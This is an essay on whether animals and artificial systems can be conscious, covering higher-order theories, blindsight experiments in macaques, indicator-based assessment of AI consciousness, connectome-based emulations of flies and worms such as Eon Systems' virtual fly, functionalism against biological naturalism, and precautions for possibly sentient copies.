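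Rosenthal's main example is a macaque called Helen. In the 1960s researchers in Lawrence Weiskrantz's laboratory removed her primary visual cortex, the area whose loss causes blindsight in humans. After adjusting, she could walk around obstacles, pick up tiny objects and catch flies in mid-air. Given what we know about humans with similar damage, Rosenthal thinks it is beyond serious question that she did all this without conscious vision. If he is right, even fluent and spontaneous behaviour doesn't show that an animal sees consciously.

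But we can only infer what Helen experienced. Humans with blindsight usually can't do what she did, and the one known patient with comparable damage avoids obstacles much less comfortably. Rosenthal suggests that the patient was too used to relying on conscious vision. Helen's brain may also have recovered some conscious vision by another route, which her behaviour alone couldn't rule out.

Rosenthal argues that neural evidence still requires a theory, because we have to know which neural differences separate conscious from unconscious states. Birch, Andrews and others are reluctant to rely on any current theory, partly because researchers disagree about which is right. Rosenthal replies that disagreement doesn't show that every theory is wrong. He compares the situation to the study of motion before modern physics, when there was no acceptable theory and the solution was to find one.

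This is a fair reply, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide now how to treat crabs. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) note in *The exploration of consciousness in insects* that there is still no agreement about which combination of mental abilities and neural functions produces consciousness in humans. *Phenomenal interface theory* takes the sensible middle position that evidence that doesn't depend on a theory is suitable for judging whether a group of animals is conscious, but doesn't explain how or why they are.

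Dennett and Rosenthal reach different conclusions about animals because they hold different theories of consciousness. Dennett's theory led him to conclude that animals are probably never in conscious mental states. Rosenthal thinks a mental state is conscious if the creature has a thought, usually an unconscious one, that it is in that state. He argues that infants have to learn which sights go with which sounds, such as their mother's face and her voice, and that this requires simple thoughts about their own sensations. Many animals have to learn such connections too, so he thinks some of their sensations are probably conscious.

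The weak step in the argument is the move from linking two sensations to having thoughts about them. An artificial network could learn to activate "face" whenever it receives "voice" without representing that it has either sensation. Rosenthal replies that an infant who hears its mother and expects to see her has a concept of her. But his theory requires the infant to have a thought about its own state, not just about its mother.

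### A test with a blank button

Rosenthal also proposes an experimental test. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig reported in 1995 on three macaques that had lost their left visual cortex and so had blindsight on the right. The monkeys touched a screen to show where a light had appeared. In some trials they could also touch a place that meant "no light". When the light was on their blind side, they touched this place whenever it was available, and otherwise often touched where the light had appeared. They never reported "no light" when a light appeared on their good side.

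The monkeys' behavior closely resembles that of a person with blindsight, who denies seeing anything but then guesses correctly. Rosenthal infers that the monkeys saw unconsciously on the blind side and consciously on the good side, because the sign of unconscious seeing was missing on the good side.

A simple machine could produce the same pattern. Suppose a robot reports "no light" whenever its strongest signal is below 5. A light on its weak side gives a signal of 3 in the right place and 1 everywhere else, so the robot reports "no light". Without that option, it picks the place with the strongest signal, which is correct. A light on its good side gives a signal of 9, so the robot never reports "no light" there. These responses don't show that the robot sees consciously on its good side.

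Rosenthal could reply that the test relies on what we know about human blindsight, and that a macaque's visual system is very similar to ours. That makes the experiment good evidence about monkeys, but the same behavior in a bee would be much weaker evidence, because a bee has no visual cortex to compare with ours.

### How much of the human brain to require

A theory that starts with humans also has to specify which human features matter. Suppose researchers find that people consciously see something only when later stages of visual processing send signals back to earlier ones. They could describe this finding in at least three ways:

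| What consciousness requires | Mouse | Honeybee | Albantakis's integrated animat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback within a cortex | Yes | No | No |
| Feedback from integrating centres to early sensory areas | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any feedback between parts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three descriptions fit the human evidence, because a healthy human brain has all three kinds of feedback. Experiments on people could narrow the choice, for example by showing that some feedback within the cortex makes no difference. But they can't easily show what a brain without a cortex would need for consciousness. *Insect Consciousness* argues that we don't yet know how to think scientifically about whether species built so differently from us are conscious, because we lack a clear measure of consciousness and an account of how it relates to its physical basis.

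Rosenthal thinks we need the human case only to identify what consciousness is, and that it doesn't commit us to every detail of the human brain. He is right, but this leaves open which details to drop. Choosing the first row of the table excludes bees before anyone has studied them, while choosing the third includes a network of a few switches.

### Applying theories to machines

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed a way to assess artificial intelligence for consciousness. They drew on several scientific theories, including global workspace theory and theories based on feedback or on higher-order representation, to list 14 "indicator properties". One indicator is a workspace of limited capacity that broadcasts information to specialised parts of the system. Another is the ability to learn from feedback and choose actions in pursuit of goals. Under their method, a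 system is a better candidate for consciousness the more indicators it has.

The 2023 report "Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence" looks at how a system works and gives little weight to whether it acts as if it were conscious, so its method is harder to fool than a list of behaviours. It found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. Its examples included a "virtual rodent", a simulated rat body that an artificial network had learned to control.

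The method works only if the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. Butlin and colleagues adopt this as a working hypothesis and leave out Tononi's integrated information theory because it conflicts with that hypothesis. If Tononi is right, a machine could have all 14 indicators and not be conscious.

The indicators are also fairly general descriptions of what the theories require, so a very simple system can meet some of them. Albantakis's integrated animat, for example, has feedback, which is a version of one indicator. Butlin and colleagues can say that meeting one indicator is only weak evidence, but how strong the evidence from several is depends on whether the descriptions keep the features that matter in humans. Copying as much of a real nervous system as possible is one way to avoid choosing those features in advance.

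## Artificial animals copied from real nervous systems

If flies feel anything, a perfect copy of a fly's nervous system would include whatever makes them feel it, even if nobody knew what that was. Attempts to make such a copy start with the animal's connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons.

To make the first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, researchers stained the brain with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and photographed the slices with an electron microscope. Software traced each neuron from slice to slice, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that you can write the result as a table of numbers. The entry Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses, or points of contact, from neuron j to neuron i, so if neuron 7 makes 20 synapses onto neuron 3, A₃,₇ is 20. A minus sign can mark a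 connection that inhibits the receiving neuron instead of exciting it.

### What the map leaves out

Counting synapses doesn't show how strong each one is. Suppose a neuron fires when its total reaches 7, and a signal reaches it through 20 synapses. If each synapse adds 0.25, the signal adds 5, which isn't enough. If a second signal arrives when half of that has leaked away, the total is 2.5 + 5 = 7.5, and the neuron fires. But if each synapse adds 0.4, the first signal adds 8 and the neuron fires at once. So the same map fits a neuron that passes on every signal and one that responds only to two in quick succession.

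The map also leaves out most of the brain's chemistry. About 30 neurons control the rhythms of a crab's stomach, and researchers have known their wiring for decades. Eve Marder and others showed that chemicals washing over these neurons can change the rhythm while the wiring stays the same. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues used light to activate neurons in living worms one at a time and recorded how other neurons responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because some neurons release chemicals that reach others without a synapse.

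Glial cells, which supply neurons with energy and clear away their chemical signals, don't normally appear in the table either. The map records one animal at one moment, so it doesn't show how the connections change as the animal learns. A map of the brain alone also leaves out the muscles and sense organs that the neurons work with.

### Forty years with a worm

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and the adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. Researchers published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. OpenWorm, a project run largely by volunteers, set out in 2011 to simulate the whole animal. Its members have simulated a soft body that moves through fluid and written software for modelling the neurons and muscles, but they haven't produced a simulated worm that does everything a real one does.

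In 2014 Timothy Busbice, who worked on the project, used a simulation of the worm's connections to control a Lego robot. A sonar sensor stood in for the worm's nose, and the robot stopped and backed away from walls. But Busbice had to decide how signals for the worm's muscles would drive the robot's two wheels, and a Braitenberg vehicle with hardly any wiring could also back away from a wall.

In 2024 Mengdi Zhao, Tiejun Huang and colleagues built a more careful model. They simulated 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and adjusted the connections until the activity resembled recordings from real worms. Their simulated body wriggled in zigzags towards an attractive source. This worked much better than copying the wiring alone, but it required recordings from living animals. The worm's wiring map is small and has been available for 40 years, so a lack of wiring data can't be the main reason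 nobody has fully simulated a worm.

### Brains without bodies, and bodies without brains

The FlyWire Consortium published a map of the adult fly brain in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simple working model. They gave every neuron the same threshold, delay and rate of leakage. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant for the whole brain, which they found by trial and error.

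Surprisingly, when Shiu and colleagues switched on the sugar-tasting neurons in their model, activity spread to a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When they switched on touch neurons in the antennae, activity reached neurons that make a fly groom. The researchers also tested the model's predictions on living flies. So for some simple behaviour, the wiring contains a lot of the information that matters. Fly brains are very similar to one another, and Mineault adds that they depend less on learning than the mammalian cortex does.

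Other researchers had built NeuroMechFly, a simulation of a fly's body without its brain. It is based on X-ray scans of a real fly, has 87 joints, and moves in a physics simulator that calculates the forces on it. The second version, from 2024, has simulated vision and smell. It also comes with programs, called controllers, that coordinate its legs for walking without using a connectome.

In 2024 Diego Aldarondo and colleagues built a virtual rodent by training an artificial neural network to move a simulated rat's body so that it imitated the recorded movements of real rats. They didn't copy the wiring of a rat's brain. Even so, the network's activity predicted the structure of activity in two of the rats' movement-related brain areas better than measurements of the rats' own movements did. A network can therefore come to resemble part of a brain because it has to solve the same problem.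 Copied wiring, however, may produce activity quite unlike the animal's, so researchers have to measure both wiring and activity.

### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, the head of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) reproduces the post. In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae, and then eats.

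Two days later Eon Systems published an explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Eon had combined Shiu's brain model with a separate model of the fly's visual system and the NeuroMechFly body. Shiu worked on the project. When the virtual fly's leg touches sugar, the program activates the brain model's sugar-sensing neurons and runs the model for 15 milliseconds. It then reads the activity of a few output neurons, mostly descending neurons, which in a real fly carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. The program passes commands to the body, which moves for 15 milliseconds, and the body's new position changes what the fly senses.

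| Behaviour | What the brain model did | What other software did |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Set the speed and direction through a few descending neurons | Coordinated the six legs |
| Grooming | Activated descending neurons when "dust" touched the antennae | Moved the legs to brush the antennae |
| Feeding | Activated a motor neuron of the proboscis when the fly tasted sugar | Turned this signal into the body's feeding movement |
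| Seeing | Received activity from the visual model, with little effect on behaviour | Predicted how the visual neurons would respond |
| Escaping | Activated escape neurons in tests without a body | Nothing yet, since the virtual body couldn't escape |

The brain model chose between a few actions, and the controllers carried them out. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord are mainly responsible for turning commands into leg movements, and Eon's model had none of them. It also used only a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons.

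Eon also had to decide how much each output neuron should move the body. Suppose the steering neurons fire 30 times a second on the left and 20 on the right. If each extra spike turns the fly by 1 degree, it turns left at 10 degrees per second. If each extra spike turns it by 10 degrees, it turns at 100 degrees per second and may swing past the food. The connectome doesn't contain this number, and Eon says it chose such numbers by hand, somewhat arbitrarily.

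According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a short script could replace the connectome and produce much the same video by telling the fly to groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk. That is a fair criticism of the video as evidence, although the signal from the model's sugar neurons did reach the proboscis through connections copied from a real fly. Shiu and colleagues had already shown this without a body, so the video added little evidence that their brain model was accurate.

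The publicity made the accuracy sound better established than it was. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* says that Shiu's model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. Wright's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* reports Eon's claim that the virtual neurons' firing matched that of real ones with 95% accuracy. Andregg gave a figure of 91% for behaviour. Predicting behaviour is very different from matching neural firing, because a model could correctly predict that a fly will extend its proboscis and still be wrong about most of the neurons in its brain.

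Some of the company's advisers objected to the word "uploaded". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had advised Eon not to use it without very good evidence. Shiu conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer "embodied model". Andregg stood by his claim, saying in an interview that TechYes reprinted that his team thought the fly was "conscious in a limited sense" because it could "smell, see, taste, etc." But by Eon's account, the visual activity was "decorative" and hardly affected what the fly did. Even if the visual activity had guided the fly perfectly, that would show only that the fly could use visual information, as Braitenberg's vehicles use light.

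### A worm that walks like a fly

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed how little we can learn about a brain from a realistic walk. They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body, linking the body's 148 sensors at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 motors in the fly's six legs, rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies.

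The result walked very much like a fly. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons, so the worm's connectome can't have contained instructions for walking. All the learning took place in the artificial network. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can reproduce an animal's behaviour accurately without reproducing its biology.

They also say a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, but they hadn't tested this, and one reviewer asked them to. Another reviewer pointed out that worms wriggle rhythmically, so the network may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. That wouldn't make the model a good copy of either animal, but its brain might matter slightly more than they suggest.

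The worm experiment also doesn't show that Eon's brain model was useless, because Eon's fly fed and groomed in response to signals that travelled through known fly circuits, which have no counterpart in the worm's brain. The obvious test would be to shuffle the connections in Eon's model and see whether the fly still feeds and grooms at the right times. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that researchers who combine connectomes with this kind of training should make such comparisons. Another neuroscientist, Srinivas Turaga, said Eon hadn't published enough detail for anyone to know whether its model was more accurate than a random network.

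A good copy should also resemble the animal in its neural activity. A fly has a ring of neurons that works as a compass, and a patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. If a copy reproduced this patch and its movement without being trained to, that would be much better evidence of accuracy than a lifelike walk. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on copying brains, also says that checking such a model requires examining its internal activity.

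### Flies that play Doom

On 3 September 2026, Google and its research partners released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. It contains 166,691 neurons and about 124 million synapses, according to Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026). Because the map includes the nerve cord, researchers can follow signals from the senses to the neurons that control the muscles, which Eon couldn't do with its map. Within days, hobbyists had connected models of this fly to video games.

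Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, connected a model of a fruit fly's brain to the shooting game *Doom*. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* reports that the program converts each frame of the game into 3,335 brightness signals and 811 colour signals for the model's eyes. The model's activity then moves the player and fires the gun. When the player is hit, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in a part of the brain that flies use for learning. This ability to change with experience makes the model more interesting than a fixed map. But Wormuth says there is no evidence yet that it learns to survive longer, and an earlier version failed tests of simple conditioning.

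Other demonstrations rely even less on the fly's nervous system. Mineault reports that a model that appeared to play the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had been trained heavily on one song, made little use of visual input, and couldn't play other songs. In most of the projects whose code he could find, the connectome didn't carry signals all the way from the senses to movement. He says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

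### The argument from copying

He is probably right about these models, but a better copy would be harder to dismiss. The argument for taking it seriously goes like this:

1. The animal feels.
2. Whether something feels depends only on its functional organisation.
3. The copy has the same functional organisation as the animal, in every respect that matters for feeling.
4. Therefore the copy feels.

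Functional organisation is the pattern of causes and effects in a system: which states lead to which others, how its surroundings affect it, and what it does as a result. A wooden abacus and an electronic calculator can have the same organisation for adding, though they are made of different materials. Functionalism is the view that mental states depend only on this kind of organisation.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The argument also avoids the problem of mimicry, because a copied circuit that produces the signs of pain does so for the same reasons as the animal's circuit. (This applies only to what the copied circuit does. Eon's walking controller learned by imitating flies, so the fly's lifelike walk is a kind of mimicry.)

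The premise that the animal feels is uncertain for flies. There is some behavioural evidence that insects feel, but none of it is conclusive. Hardly anyone doubts that mice feel.

### Rain and arithmetic

The best-known argument for functionalism about experience comes from David Chalmers. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace the neurons in your brain with chips, one at a time. Each chip responds to incoming signals exactly as the old neuron did, so your behaviour never changes. If chips can't support experience, your experience must disappear at some point. It could vanish suddenly when the surgeons replace a particular neuron, but it is hard to believe that one neuron could make such a difference. Or it could fade while you sincerely keep saying that the pain in your tooth is as bad as ever. Chalmers finds this implausible too, because you would be thinking clearly and yet be completely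 wrong about your own experience. He concludes that your experience would most likely stay the same.

Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues instead for biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things, which a computer running the right program may lack. Seth thinks that brains, unlike computers, have no clean division between software and hardware, because a neuron's activity is closely linked to how it uses energy and keeps itself alive. He also thinks that feelings originate in the brain's regulation of a living body. If he is right, Chalmers's surgeons may be unable to replace neurons with chips, since a chip that did everything a neuron does would need a metabolism.

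A functionalist can reply that metabolism is also a pattern of causes and effects. If metabolism matters because it changes a neuron's signals, a sufficiently detailed copy can include those changes. Seth's view is an alternative to functionalism only if being alive involves something that matters for sentience and that a simulation of the same processes would lack.

Seth has compared the belief that a simulated brain would be conscious to the belief that a computer simulating a rainstorm would be wet inside. Karl Friston, whose theory inspired the Pong experiment with living neurons, told Wright that inferring experience from a simulation of a conscious system is "a category error". But a computer that simulates a calculator really does add. The rain comparison illustrates Seth's position, but it can't show that feeling is more like rain than like addition, which is what functionalists and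 biological naturalists disagree about.

A middle position is that feeling depends on regulating a real body, which needn't be made of living cells. On this view, a copied fly brain might feel if it were in a robot that had to keep itself working, but might not in a virtual body. Similarly, an artificial heart pumps real blood even though its parts differ from a living heart's, while a simulated heart pumps none. It's also not obvious that living cells are enough for feeling, since few people think that a dish of neurons feels pain.

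Biological naturalists need to say which property of living things matters for sentience. Until they do, we can't check whether a given machine has that property. Functionalists have a similar problem, because they need to say how much of an animal's organisation a copy must share.

### How faithful is faithful enough?

The claim that a "sufficiently faithful" copy feels is circular if the phrase just means faithful enough to feel. At the coarsest level, the organisation of a feeding fly is that it extends its proboscis in response to sugar, which a script can copy. At the finest level, it includes every molecule. Intermediate levels include the firing of each neuron, the strength of each synapse and the effects of each chemical signal.

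Current fly models leave out some of the details that seem most relevant to feeling. Eon says that its model largely lacks internal states, learning and hormonal changes. The virtual fly has no hunger, for example, whereas a real fly responds differently to sugar when it is full. A copy without hunger or the chemicals that change how bees respond to sugar might detect sugar but have nothing that could make it pleasant. So even a functionalist has good reason to doubt that Eon's fly feels.

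Anaesthetics are another useful test. Isoflurane acts on proteins in a neuron's membrane, and Shiu's model has no such proteins. A programmer could imitate the drug by weakening the model's signals, but would first have to decide what the drug does. A more detailed copy that contained the proteins might lose the same patterns of activity as a living fly does, without being programmed to. That would be impressive evidence that the copy was accurate, but it wouldn't show that the copy felt anything before the drug.

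The premise that matters most at the moment is that the copy is good enough, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that flies feel, a 50% chance that functional organisation is all that matters for feeling, and a 1% chance that Eon's virtual fly copies enough of that organisation. The argument then supports only a 0.15% chance that the virtual fly feels (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.01). A much better copy might raise the 1% to 80%, and the result to 12%. The result can't go above 15% however good the copy is, because the doubts about flies and functionalism remain. For an equally good copy of a mouse, with a 98% chance that mice feel, the result is about 39%.

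### What we would owe a copied animal

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch argues that we should take precautions before we are sure that something is sentient. He calls something a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if we know enough to work out what might harm it. He counts insects as candidates. If researchers emulate a candidate animal's brain, and the emulation shows the same signs of sentience as the animal, Birch thinks we should treat the emulation as a candidate too. He argues that precautions should be proportionate to the risk, and that the public should have a say in what is proportionate.

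Someone who agrees with Friston could reply that a simulated fly doesn't need protection from pain any more than a simulated city needs protection from simulated rain. Birch doesn't have to disprove this, because his case depends on the fact that people reasonably disagree about functionalism. Someone who is fairly confident, but not certain, that Seth is right still has some reason to be careful with a very good copy of a mouse.

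Deciding when the precautions should begin is harder. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026), the technology blogger Matt Webb mentions more than a hundred demonstrations with simulated flies, including one that runs on a computer desktop. He thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient, but the demonstrations make him uneasy, and he isn't sure why. Requiring an ethics committee to approve each of these flies would be absurd. But if the rules apply only to faithful copies, someone has to measure how faithful each copy is. Eon is drafting a framework for this and has said it will ask for comments, but a company that promotes the idea of uploading shouldn't be the one to decide what counts as a faithful copy.

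Some precautions would take little effort. The *Doom* program stimulates neurons that help real flies learn from punishment. This is almost certainly harmless in the present model, but a researcher with a much better copy could avoid stimulating those neurons unless an experiment required it. They could also limit how many copies run at once, since a computer can repeat a bad experience thousands of times overnight.

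Birch also thinks regulation should come before the technology, and Eon's plans show why. Wright reports that the company hopes to simulate a mouse's connectome, with about 70 million neurons, within two years. This is very ambitious, since researchers spent nine years mapping just part of a mouse's visual system. But if anyone succeeds, we won't be able to dismiss the simulation's sentience by doubting that mice feel.

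Good emulations could spare many living animals from experiments, which is one of the best reasons to build them. But an emulation would be useful for pain research only if it responded to injuries and painkillers as the animal does, and for the same internal reasons. The more closely it matched the animal in these ways, the more reason we would have to worry that it felt pain too.
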